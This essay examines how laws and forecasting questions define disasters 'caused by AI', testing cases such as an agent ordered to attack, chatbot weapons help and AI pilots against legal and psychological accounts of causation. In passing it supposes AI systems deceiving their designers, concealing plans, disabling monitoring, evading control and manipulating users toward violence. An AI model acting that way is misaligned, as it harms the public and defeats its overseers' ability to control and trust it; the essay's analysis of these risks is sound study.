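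- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or other criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

For these weapons, it is enough that the model assists. For cyberattacks and other crimes, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight, which is close to the strictest reading of the decision test. The legislature used different tests because it treated a model's help as dangerous enough by itself when the weapon could kill thousands, but not when a person used the model to plan a burglary.

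The law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The exclusion for public information resembles Eterevsky's ruling on Manifold that a bomb the terrorists could have built from a manual doesn't count, since in both cases the AI gave the attackers something they could have found elsewhere. But a chatbot that collects, explains and corrects public information for a novice may provide a great deal of uplift, and it isn't obvious how the exclusion applies to that.

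The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. If another person inflicted the harm, that person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill's broad obligations weren't specific enough, and she agreed with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments, which align the act with California's law, on March 27, 2026. The new definition, quoted in Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaces "caused or materially enabled" with "materially contribute" and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

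The change could matter in a close case. Enabling an attack means making it possible, which sounds like a but-for cause, whereas a contribution can be material without being necessary. Britain's House of Lords relied on this idea in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), where a steelworker had breathed silica dust from two sources and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He won because the dust from that source had materially contributed to his lung disease, and he didn't have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without it. American courts may read the phrase differently in a law about AI, but its ordinary meaning would cover the AI agent that blacked out the grid at the same time as the human hackers.

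Both laws define risks that developers must plan for, so a developer can comply without working out how a particular attack would have gone without AI. A forecasting question that borrowed "materially contribute" would be easier to satisfy than one with a but-for clause, though someone would still have to decide how large a contribution is material.

The definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are broader still. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. This adds a condition about scale but keeps the same causal test. If an AI helped with a weapon used in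 an attack, it indirectly led to the deaths, so the attack counts as an AI disaster if it is destructive enough.

This breadth makes sense for collecting reports, since an agency can discard a doubtful report later but can't study one it never received. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite danger, missing incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need a stronger response and tested them on ten real and constructed incidents, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and psychological harm. They found design patterns that lead to systematic under-detection, and that the criteria depend partly on their underlying definitions. A forecasting question resolves to a single answer, so nobody can remove doubtful cases afterward. If its criteria included "directly or indirectly", it would soon count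 disasters in which AI was only in the background.

### The five cases under the contribution test

The table judges the five test cases under four of these rules. Under the OECD's definition of an incident, all five count.

| Case | Tournament's definition | Manifold's massive catastrophe | Metaculus's "resulting principally" | California and, from 2027, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Yes, if the people would almost certainly have failed without recent AI help | Yes, in most versions | Probably no | Yes, for expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
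| Order | Yes; doubtful if the person could easily have done it another way | Yes | Probably yes | Yes, for a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight |
| Strike | Yes, if people would almost certainly not have picked the target | Yes | Probably no | Probably no |
| Crash | Yes, if the AI's flying caused it | Yes | Yes | No, unless the AI evaded control |
| Building | Yes, if the AI's design was at fault | Yes | Probably yes | No, unless the AI evaded control |

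The answers in the last column are almost the reverse of those under the decision test. The crash is the clearest Yes under the decision test, but an accidental crash is neither a weapon nor a crime, so it falls outside the California definition. The weapon is usually a No under the decision test, but it is the first item on California's list. A question that took its criteria from the statute would therefore cover a different set of disasters from one that used the decision test.

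Under the tournament's definition, the case where a person orders an AI agent to attack depends on what that person could have done without the agent. If the person has no technical skill and the attack is sophisticated, the agent is clearly a but-for cause. If a professional hacker gives the same order to save time, the attack would probably have happened anyway, but there would still be a good case that the agent was its direct cause. The question about companies doesn't offer direct causation as an alternative, so the professional's attack might not count.

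For the crash and the building, the answer depends on what would have replaced the AI. If a human pilot would have flown the same route, the AI caused the crash if that pilot would have avoided it. But suppose the airline opened the route only because it no longer needed pilots, and the aircraft hits a flock of birds that no pilot could have escaped. Without AI there would have been no flight, so the crash meets a literal but-for clause even though the AI flew perfectly. Comparing the AI with a competent human doing the same job gives a more sensible answer. The same approach works for the building, by comparing the AI's design with one by an ordinary engineer for the same site.

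The strike needs the same comparison, but it is less clear what people would have done without the AI. Analysts working by hand might have found the same address a month later, or they might have found so few targets that the army never struck it. If the AI's main effect was to produce more targets than people could have found, most of the strikes in a campaign could meet the but-for clause, even though nobody could show which ones would have happened anyway.

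## Tests of malfunction, intention and fault

An AI agent that obeys an order to cause a disaster may make hundreds of decisions without error, picking targets and working around obstacles to deliver what its user asked for. Such a case is therefore usually a Yes under the decision test, even though the AI hasn't malfunctioned. Conversely, if a translation system drops the word "not" from a chemical plant's safety instructions, and workers then mix two substances that explode, the system has malfunctioned without deciding anything about the plant.

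Some question writers care more about whether something went wrong than about who decided. They may require that the AI surprised its operators, that nobody in charge meant the harm, or that the AI is mainly to blame. An AI pilot that flies a working aircraft into a mountain would normally meet all three requirements. The three requirements give different answers when people gave orders, skipped checks or approved the AI's work.

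### Unexpected behavior

Two Metaculus questions are about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Ånestrand's survey of the disaster questions, the event has to "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". It doesn't count if a human ordered the AI to cause the disaster, or if human negligence caused it, for example because nobody monitored the AI properly.

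Whether behavior is unexpected depends on how one describes it. A company that runs 10,000 self-driving trucks may be able to predict how many will crash next year, but not which ones or why. For a question about a single event, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone expected that particular crash.

The distinction matters more for the rogue-AI questions on Manifold, which also require that the AI's operators couldn't reasonably have predicted its actions. The threshold is a million deaths within 365 days, added up across deadly incidents from different AI systems. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and were 10% safer, they would still kill more than a million people a year. The carmakers could have predicted that total from earlier figures, so the deaths presumably wouldn't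 count, and few people would call those cars rogue.

The rogue-AI questions also exclude deaths that result from human decisions, such as deaths in war, if the AI was merely a tool or assistant. That rules out the weapon case, though perhaps not an AI-controlled weapon that turns on its own side. Incidents don't count either if the operators knew of the risks and ignored them.

Excluding known risks could defeat the purpose of the questions. Their background text cites researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, who have warned that highly capable systems could be catastrophic if their goals conflict with human values. An operator who has read this text knows of the risk in general. If general knowledge were enough to make a risk known, the exclusion would rule out the disaster that the questions are about.

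The risk therefore has to be more specific, as when a test showed this model trying to disable its monitoring and the company released it anyway. Even then, a company that tests its models thoroughly is more likely to have known of the danger than one that doesn't test them. The question could resolve No for the first company and Yes for the second after the same disaster. The requirement that the operators couldn't "reasonably" have predicted the AI's actions reduces this problem, since ordinary testing would have shown the careless company what to expect.

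A malfunction question also combines very different kinds of failure. An AI pilot that misreads its altitude and an AI that secretly pursues its own plan are both behaving unexpectedly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a separate question for hidden plans after an interviewee said that one warning sign would be an AI doing something bad or deceptive that, according to fault analysis, wasn't a mistake. One way the question can resolve Yes is if an AI from one of the three leading labs does $10,000 of damage through an action its designers didn't intend, and an expert panel concludes that it was concealing its plan or deceiving people about it. The damage threshold is this low because the interviewee wanted to know about deception. Someone with the same worry would learn little from a Yes on the Metaculus questions until investigators had worked out what kind of malfunction it was.

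### How many accidents the negligence exclusion removes

The main objection to the Metaculus criteria is that they may exclude most real accidents. After nearly any disaster, investigators can find someone who could have supervised better, and they have a reason to look, because their job is to recommend changes.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the difficulty. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. This was a serious failure of the AI. But the safety driver was looking at her phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate oversight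 of its drivers among the contributing factors. A disaster with the same causes and a hundred deaths would probably fail the Metaculus criteria, which give poor monitoring as their example of negligence.

One reply is that negligence means falling short of reasonable care, and reasonable care isn't perfect care. An operator who monitors an AI as well as the best companies do, and still misses a failure, hasn't been negligent. This reply is right as far as it goes, but the standard of care rises with the size of the possible disaster. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that lawyers still use. A person is negligent if

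B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would have prevented the harm.

Suppose better monitoring would have removed a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster. The operator should have been willing to spend up to $1 million on it if the disaster would have caused a $1 billion loss, and up to $200 million if the loss would have been $200 billion. An operator who spent $10 million on monitoring and declined to spend another $5 million might have taken reasonable care against the smaller disaster but not against the larger one. The exclusion could therefore remove a larger share of events from the $200 billion question than from the $1 billion question, at least if the operator could have foreseen how much damage was possible.

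Metaculus forecasters don't seem to read the exclusion so broadly, since they put the smaller event at 80% when Ånestrand surveyed the questions. They may assume it covers only gross failures, such as leaving an AI unwatched for a weekend. Or they may have paid more attention to the headline, which doesn't mention negligence.

There is still a good reason for the exclusion. If an AI causes a disaster because its operator turned off the alarms, the remedy is to leave them on, but nobody yet knows how to prevent a disaster that an AI causes despite careful operators. A question limited to disasters that good practice wouldn't have prevented is therefore useful to someone who wants to know whether people can control AI. It is the wrong question for an insurer or a hospital deciding how much harm to prepare for, because careless operators will cause some of that harm.

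Question writers can handle mixed causes less drastically. Another question by McCaslin and colleagues has the condition that an AI causes at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage within a year, and that later analyses can't attribute the incident "entirely to human error/malice". A disaster like the one in Tempe would count, because the software failed as well as the driver. But a disaster caused mostly by people could also count because of a minor AI failure. If saboteurs wreck a dam and the AI that runs the warning sirens reacts a minute late, an analyst could truthfully write that people weren't entirely to blame.

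Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* accepts incidents that result from a problem with an AI system or from misuse of one, but for autonomous equipment it excludes those due to error by an operator, pilot, driver or user. Oddly, this means an incident can be excluded because a driver made an honest mistake but can count because somebody abused the system. A trader who objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously" predicted, "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything".

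### Harm that nobody in charge intended

An intention test avoids the problem of negligence, because an airline that skips its safety checks doesn't intend its aircraft to crash, so the crash still counts. The test leaves out disasters in which the AI did what a person wanted, such as a massacre that a dictator planned and an AI carried out.

McCaslin and colleagues used such a test in a question about AI causing more than a million deaths by 2050, in one incident or in related incidents within a year. An interviewee had described powerful AI systems that control many things in the physical world and cause deaths through loss of control of military systems, a war or some other accident. To exclude intended killings, the question requires an expert panel to find that no human with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions intended the deaths. This applies only "if such humans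 exist", so the condition is met automatically if an AI has escaped everyone's control.

The interviewee also worried that governments wouldn't react properly. The question therefore resolves Yes only if, within two years, a panel finds that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. The question appeared on Metaculus as *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024). That headline is about the policy response and doesn't mention intentions.

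Eight skilled forecasters judged how much the question's answer would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. On average, they rated the question at 6.34% of the maximum possible value of information, the highest of the 23 questions compared. The runner-up scored 3.55%. The exact ranking means little with so few people, and one forecaster accounts for most of the runner-up's score. Still, it makes sense that forecasters would learn a lot from a million deaths that nobody in charge wanted and that governments then did little about.

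The panel has to consider whether people intended the deaths, which is a separate question from whether they directed the AI. Suppose a person orders an agent to black out a country's power grid, hoping to embarrass the government, and a million people die in unheated homes and hospitals without power. The person directed the attack but didn't intend the deaths, so the event could count.

The blackout would probably not count under a claim that the linguist Christopher Potts wrote for a forecasting exercise at Stanford University. The claim is that before 2030, an "autonomous AI" will cause harm costing more than $1 billion through actions that "were not the result of deliberate guidance by humans". The blackout was the result of deliberate guidance, whatever the person thought would follow. In the exercise, *Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025), small groups could revise the claim before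 scoring it from 0 to 100.

The evidence Potts offered the groups shows how hard it is to find clear examples. In 2008, Google News put a current date on an old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy, and the company's shares briefly plunged. No human told the software to do that. But Potts also listed a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon and deepfake recordings of a candidate in Slovakia's elections that year. People presumably made and spread those fakes on purpose, so it would be hard to argue that a more damaging version of either met the condition about human guidance. The examples are still relevant to the other half of the claim, which concerns how much damage AI can do.

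An intention test also has to specify whose intentions matter, because the people who build an AI, the company that deploys it and the customer who uses it may want different things. In another question, McCaslin and colleagues define accidental damage as damage "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed" the AI. If a customer orders a company's agent to attack a hospital, and neither the designers nor the company intended the attack, the damage is accidental by this definition unless giving an agent a task counts as deploying it. The damage in the weapon case could also count as accidental, if one accepts that the chatbot caused it.

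Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a market on $100 million in damage during 2026, has a similar gap. In its description, "loss of control" can mean that the AI operates in ways its developers didn't intend, evades human oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. An agent that obeys a criminal fits at least two of these descriptions, although the criminal never lost control of it. An AI wrote the market's description, and nobody seems to have checked it against the case of an agent following orders. McCaslin and colleagues' wording about nominal control is better because it includes the customer.

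### Blame

Fault tests require a judgment about how the AI behaved. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user, created a series of markets titled "Does an AI disaster kill..." and defined almost every word of the title. "Does" means that the AI was the main cause, not some external circumstance. The deaths must come from a single source, but they can accumulate over months if the same glitch keeps killing people, and continuing deaths from something like a poisoned atmosphere also count. The AI must also have acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgment.

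This series excludes orders only if the AI followed them correctly and "we agree" that the person was authorized to give them. A president who orders an AI-controlled army to attack would normally be authorized, so those deaths wouldn't count. Most people wouldn't consider a terrorist authorized to give an agent the same order, and an agent that commits a massacre for a terrorist has done something malicious. The order case can therefore resolve Yes in this series, although it fails the malfunction test and usually the intention test. Deaths could also count if an AI misunderstands a lawful order and bombs the wrong city, because it didn't follow the order correctly.

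The markets in the series on disasters before 2040 have thresholds from 100 deaths to a billion. Their creator, scrooge mcduck, explains in *scrooge mcduck's shortform* that markets on human extinction work more like opinion polls, because nobody can collect on a Yes. The series is meant to show how the probability falls as the number of deaths rises. Plagues, wars and financial disasters roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of at least x deaths is proportional to x<sup>−a</sup> for some constant a. If a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability about in half.

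The exclusion of authorized orders could distort this curve. Most deliberate killings of millions of people were wars and state campaigns ordered by officials. If AI disasters follow the same pattern, the exclusion will remove a larger share of the biggest disasters than of smaller ones, and the probabilities will fall faster than the real chance of dying in an event that AI carries out. The creator admits that the series has gray areas, and hasn't decided how to treat an AI-designed bioweapon.

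Carlini's "primary cause" rule, in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, depends only on who is legally or morally at fault. Legal fault can't be the literal standard, because an AI isn't a legal person anywhere. A court would hold its maker, owner or user liable, and the question could never resolve Yes. Carlini's example of self-driving cars clarifies the rule. A car that runs a red light is at fault in the way a human driver would be, whoever pays the damages.

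In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wanted to know how much damage AI could do if people trusted it with more important decisions and it failed. He also mentions the worry that a misaligned AI might cause mass destruction intentionally. He says that an "AI system" can do anything as long as it receives no human input. He presumably allows an initial order and rules out only help along the way, because he counts current language models, which normally act on a prompt. An agent that carries out a terrorist's order could therefore be an AI system by this definition, even though the terrorist would still be primarily at fault.

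The forecasts Carlini collected suggest that the rule was easy to forget. Respondents gave a range for the damage within any three days. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) reports that many who gave low answers explained that AI wouldn't be plugged directly into large critical infrastructure so soon. They were thinking about AI in control of something, which is what the rule is meant to cover. However, Carlini noticed that most respondents expected more than a few billion dollars of damage and also doubted that AI would much improve non-experts' ability to cause harm. He guessed that they expected experts to do the damage with AI. Under his own rule, that damage shouldn't count if the experts did it on purpose, because they would be at fault. The two answers would fit together better if respondents were expecting accidents.

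### The five cases

The table sets the questions' size thresholds aside and judges only the cause.

| Question | Weapon | Order | Strike | Crash | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction before 2032 | No | No | Only if the AI misidentified the target and nobody was negligent | Yes, unless negligence caused it | Yes, if nobody was negligent |
| Rogue AI | No | No | No | Yes, unless the operators could have predicted it | Yes, unless the operators could have predicted it |
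| Million deaths | No | No, if the person intended the deaths | Probably yes, if the officer didn't intend the civilian deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford claim | No | No | Probably no | Yes | Doubtful, since a design tool may not be autonomous |
| "Does an AI disaster kill" | Undecided | Yes, unless the person was authorized | Only if the AI's poor judgment was the main cause | Yes, if the AI flew badly | Yes, if the AI's design was poor |
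| "Primary cause" | No | Probably no | Probably no | Yes, if the AI was at fault | Yes, if nobody reviewed the design |

The two intention tests can give different results for the strike. The officer deliberately approved the attack, so it resulted from human guidance and doesn't meet the criteria in the Stanford claim. If the officer thought the building held only soldiers, the civilian deaths weren't intended, and the million-deaths question could count them. The panel would still have to agree that the AI caused the deaths, which is easier if the AI labeled a school as a barracks than if it correctly reported soldiers in a crowded street.

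A plane crash doesn't always count as a Yes just because an AI was flying. If an AI pilot flies well and lightning destroys both engines, the AI hasn't malfunctioned and nobody would blame it. The million-deaths question has no condition about how well the AI performed, so only the word "cause" can exclude such a crash.

The malfunction criteria and Carlini's rule can give opposite answers about the building. If nobody reviewed the AI's drawings before construction began, the collapse is the AI's fault, going by Carlini's bridge example. But failing to review them was probably negligent, so the malfunction questions would resolve No. If an experienced engineer reviewed the drawings with reasonable care, missed a subtle flaw and signed off, nobody was negligent and the collapse can count as a malfunction. Under Carlini's rule, the fault is then the engineer's rather than the AI's, at least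 if people knew that the AI was fallible.

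## Weapons that AI only helped to develop

Scrooge McDuck's markets have no settled answer for the weapon case, although Jonathan Ray asked about something close to it. He described a laboratory that uses AI to design a bioweapon, which then starts a pandemic like COVID-19 and kills more than 10 million people. McDuck called this a hard question and offered three considerations instead of a rule:

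- The easier it is to point to a blunder by the laboratory's workers or managers, the less the pandemic counts as an AI disaster.
- The worse the laboratory's safety record, the less McDuck would attribute the pandemic to the AI.
- The more the AI's work explains how infectious and deadly the pathogen is, the more the pandemic counts.

The considerations about blunders and safety records concern human fault, while the one about the pathogen is a kind of contribution test. The two kinds conflict if an AI did nearly all the design and a careless technician let the pathogen out. McDuck didn't say how to weigh them. Manifold lets creators resolve a market to a percentage, which would suit a sliding scale, but traders would have to guess whether McDuck would settle on 30% or 70%.

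Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same problem in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, where the deaths have to occur within three months. He expected that an AI able to kill so many people would usually kill everyone, which leaves only a narrow range of disasters that kill half a billion people and still allow Manifold to pay out. He thought the most likely of these was that somebody would use an AI short of superintelligence to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?" The market's description only repeats its title, and the reply he received was about another part of his comment, so a trader who agrees with him about the most likely route has to guess the answer to price the market.

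### The argument from human choice

Market creators who leave out assistance rarely defend the choice. Eterevsky simply stated his view. An argument for it could go like this:

1. People chose to make the weapon, and people chose to use it.
2. When somebody who knows the facts freely chooses to do harm, that choice breaks the causal chain between the harm and whatever helped earlier.
3. The harm is therefore the people's doing, and the AI was one of their tools, like a manual or a microscope.

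The claim about the causal chain comes from law. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré concluded that when ordinary people pick out "the cause" from all the conditions an event depended on, they look for something abnormal and give a special place to free and deliberate human actions. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) quotes their rule that such an act "negatives causal connection" if the person is informed and intends to exploit a situation created by something earlier. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

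Hart and Honoré describe someone who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to go out when a second person, who isn't working with the first, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought people would say that the second person caused the fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to the cigarette. In the weapon case, the chatbot's help corresponds to the cigarette and the attack to the petrol.

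Britain's House of Lords applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision. Kennedy had supplied a syringe that was ready to use, and he knew what the man would do with it. If he didn't cause the death, it is hard to see how a chatbot that explained a method to people who kept their plans secret could have caused the deaths that followed.

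Some philosophers go further. Bertram (2005), in *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, describes an argument that Doyle made after the London bombings of July 2005. Doyle held that genuine human actions can't be causes of other human actions, because the cause of an action is a person and not an event. On this view, help given to attackers would not be a cause of an attack they freely carried out, however much help they had. But few question writers would accept all the consequences. Eterevsky counts a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide as an AI-caused disaster, and on Doyle's view it would be hard to say that the chatbot caused anything the victims did freely. The legal version is more useful here because it leaves room for choices that weren't free or informed.

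### Whether people made all the choices

By definition, people choose the goal and the use in the weapon case, but a chatbot can influence both without anyone asking it to decide. If a group asks for the most practical way to carry out an attack, the answer may determine what kind of weapon they build and even whom they can attack with it. The group can reject the suggestion, but they may know too little to think of another.

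Psychologists have studied a similar division of labor between people. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes a decider, who sets a goal, from an implementer, who achieves it. According to the paper, people hold implementers partly responsible because implementers work out where, when and how to reach the goal, and because they directly cause the outcome. A chatbot that plans an attack works out these details, but the group directly causes the outcome.

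Someone who favors the exclusion can answer that an AI that chose the means and the target did more than assist. It controlled much of the plan, so the event may count even under a fairly narrow decision test. This is a good answer, but it makes the exclusion narrower and harder to apply. Whoever resolves the question would need to know whether the AI or the attackers first suggested each part of the plan, and the only record might be a chat history that the attackers deleted.

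An AI could also affect how freely someone chooses to attack, for example if a chatbot spends months encouraging a lonely user's belief that an attack would be justified. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo confirmed earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible for an act if another agent manipulated them into it.

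Courts have reached similar results. Antje du Bois-Pedain's *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses *R v Field*, in which a man secretly drugged a victim for months to make him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim chose to drink it and died, but the Court of Appeal upheld the man's conviction. If an AI manipulated the attackers in this way, the argument from human choice would fail.

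Ray's pandemic is different because nobody seems to have chosen to release the pathogen. McDuck's answer about blunders and safety records suggests that it escaped by accident. If so, no deliberate choice to do harm came between the AI's design and the deaths, and Hart and Honoré's rule gives no reason to rule out the AI as a cause. Carelessness doesn't usually break the chain of causation in court either. In Du Bois-Pedain's example, an attacker can still be a cause of the victim's death even if doctors treated the wound negligently.

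McDuck's approach is almost the reverse, because a human blunder makes the pandemic count less. This makes sense for a market about blame. But a question writer who excludes weapons because "people chose to use them" still has to say how the question resolves if a weapon kills millions before anyone has chosen to use it.

### Helpers who could see it coming

Criminal law holds many helpers responsible for what other people freely choose to do. Someone who lends a gun for a murder can be guilty of the murder. The encyclopedia entry *Accomplices* explains that a helper faces the same punishment as the person who commits the crime, provided the helper knew about the crime and intended it to succeed. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, says that the state of mind the law should require has been in dispute for more than a century.

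This doesn't show that the helper *caused* the murder. Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer who followed Hart and Honoré, thought the law needs special rules for accomplices because the murderer's free choice breaks the causal link. Du Bois-Pedain thinks a helper can contribute causally to another person's crime, and that the rules on accomplices specify and limit the responsibility that follows.

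Either way, the comparison fits most chatbots badly. A chatbot that believes it is helping with a student's coursework doesn't know about the crime or want it to succeed. The comparison fits much better if the model could tell from the conversation what the group was planning and helped anyway.

A more serious objection concerns harm that the supplier could foresee. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's rule and proposed a sliding scale, on which the more expectable a human action is, the "less likely it is to negative causal connection", whether or not the action is voluntary. If developers expect some users to ask for help with weapons, an attack is an expectable result of releasing a model that provides that help.

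In *Environment Agency v Empress Car* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock, and an unknown person deliberately opened the tap, so the oil ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had still caused the pollution, because vandalism of this kind is an ordinary fact of life. *Proximate Cause Explained* recounts an American case, *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, in which a shop owner sold an air gun to a boy and a child was injured months later. The court held the shop owner responsible despite what several other people had done in between. Some of those people were children, however, so little follows from the case about the informed adults in Hart and Honoré's rule.

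In *Empress Car*, the pollution case, Lord Hoffmann gave a good explanation for apparent inconsistencies like the one between that case and *Kennedy*. The right answer to a question about cause depends on why one is asking. If a thief steals a radio that the owner left in his car, then for the purposes of the thief's trial, the thief caused the loss. The owner's wife, annoyed at the third theft in a year, might reasonably say that the owner caused it. The argument from human choice therefore shows only that there is a respectable sense of "cause" in which assistance never causes a disaster. A question writer has to decide whether forecasters need that sense.

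### Manuals and missing expertise

The comparison with a manual makes the exclusion seem more obvious than it is. Like a consultant, a chatbot can answer a group's specific questions and explain why its last attempt failed, which a manual cannot do. This help could make a large difference to people who lack the skills. Eterevsky accepted a version of this point in his ruling on bombs, when he said he would count a new and much more powerful type that ChatGPT had invented.

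The objection doesn't refute the decision test, because supplying expertise isn't the same as making a decision, just as a microscope may be indispensable to a biologist without choosing the experiment. But a question writer who adopts the test has to accept that the question could resolve No even if an AI was indispensable to developing a weapon that killed a million people.

People don't seem to judge AI tools as they judge other tools. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people stories about a driver with an AI assistant that only issued warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a 200-point scale. When there was a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant switched on than with it off, and the assistant's rating was 47 points higher.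 The assistant still scored 68 points less than the driver. When the driver avoided the crash, the two received about the same credit.

The participants nevertheless described the assistant as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced it with a warning system that didn't use AI, and participants no longer split responsibility in this way. So the word "AI" affected how people assigned responsibility, even though the system did the same job. But none of the drivers meant to crash, and people may be less willing to split the blame when the human user is a murderer.

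Rules about what a system is supposed to do may matter too. Summers describes an experiment in which an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Both usually do this, but only the assistant is allowed to. Later, the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (average 2.2) and to disagree that the assistant did (average −1.2).

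By analogy, people might blame a chatbot that breaks its developer's rules against helping with weapons more than a search engine that finds the same papers. The verdict would then depend on the developer's policy. A model released without such rules might seem less of a cause than a model that broke strict rules once, even if both gave the same help.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments partly support Hart and Honoré. Psychologists have tested their forest fire example, and Summers reports that participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that fanned them. This result doesn't show how much blame remains for whoever acted earlier.

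In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 people in Britain about Adam, who gives Ben detailed instructions for attacking a woman. Ben carries them out and she dies. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated Ben 90 and Adam 75 for causal responsibility, and Ben 91 and Adam 83 for blame. Ben's deliberate act made him the main cause in their eyes, but they still held Adam largely responsible.

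In a second experiment with 99 people, some read that the woman survived with a permanently damaged leg and later died when the leg made her fall down the stairs. They gave the two men similar ratings, all above 75 on average. A third experiment varied what each man had intended. Participants were more lenient toward Adam only if he hadn't intended her death, whatever Ben had intended. This is some evidence for treating an unwitting chatbot leniently. But Adam proposed the crime, which is more than the chatbot does in the weapon case.

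*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which a person and an AI contribute to hacking bank accounts. The table gives the average causal ratings from two of them, again from 0 to 100. About 50 to 80 people judged each version.

| Version of the story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 82 | 62 |
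| A person asks the AI for money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a person to make money by hacking, and the person does | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

The top three rows fit the decision test fairly well. The AI does the hacking in all three, but people see it as the main cause only when it chose the means. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. This is evidence for drawing the line at control of the plan, as Eterevsky does, rather than at the choice of goal.

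In the bottom row, a person freely chooses the crime after an innocent suggestion from the AI, and the AI's rating is low. The weapon case probably belongs between the bottom two rows. People again choose to do harm on their own initiative, but the AI's help contributes directly to the harmful act. None of the five experiments includes an AI that supplies the expertise for a crime and leaves the rest to people.

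In the closest version of their study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two parts. A language model turned the user's order to hack into concrete steps, and a separate tool carried them out. The 80 participants gave the user a causal rating of 89, the tool 57 and the language model 52. So people see a planner as a substantial cause even when the user chose the crime. However, this planner also directed the tool that committed it.

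Another version added the company that developed the AI. The company had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Although a malicious user then ordered the attack, participants gave the developer a causal rating of 78, compared with 54 for the AI. The user's rating wasn't significantly higher than the developer's. If ordinary readers think this way, they will see a company that knew about the danger as a cause of the harm, even when someone else freely chose to do it. They may still hesitate to say that the AI caused the harm, because they blame the company.

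These ratings can't resolve a forecasting question, because nobody has said whether a rating of 52 out of 100 counts as a Yes. People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who thought one could blame machines blamed the AI system about as much as its developer and user. Two people who disagree about this could read "caused by AI" in opposite ways and both think their reading was common sense. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that once people understand their everyday notion of causation, they may not want to rely on it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how forecasters will read a vague question than of what "caused by AI" should mean.

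### What each choice is useful for

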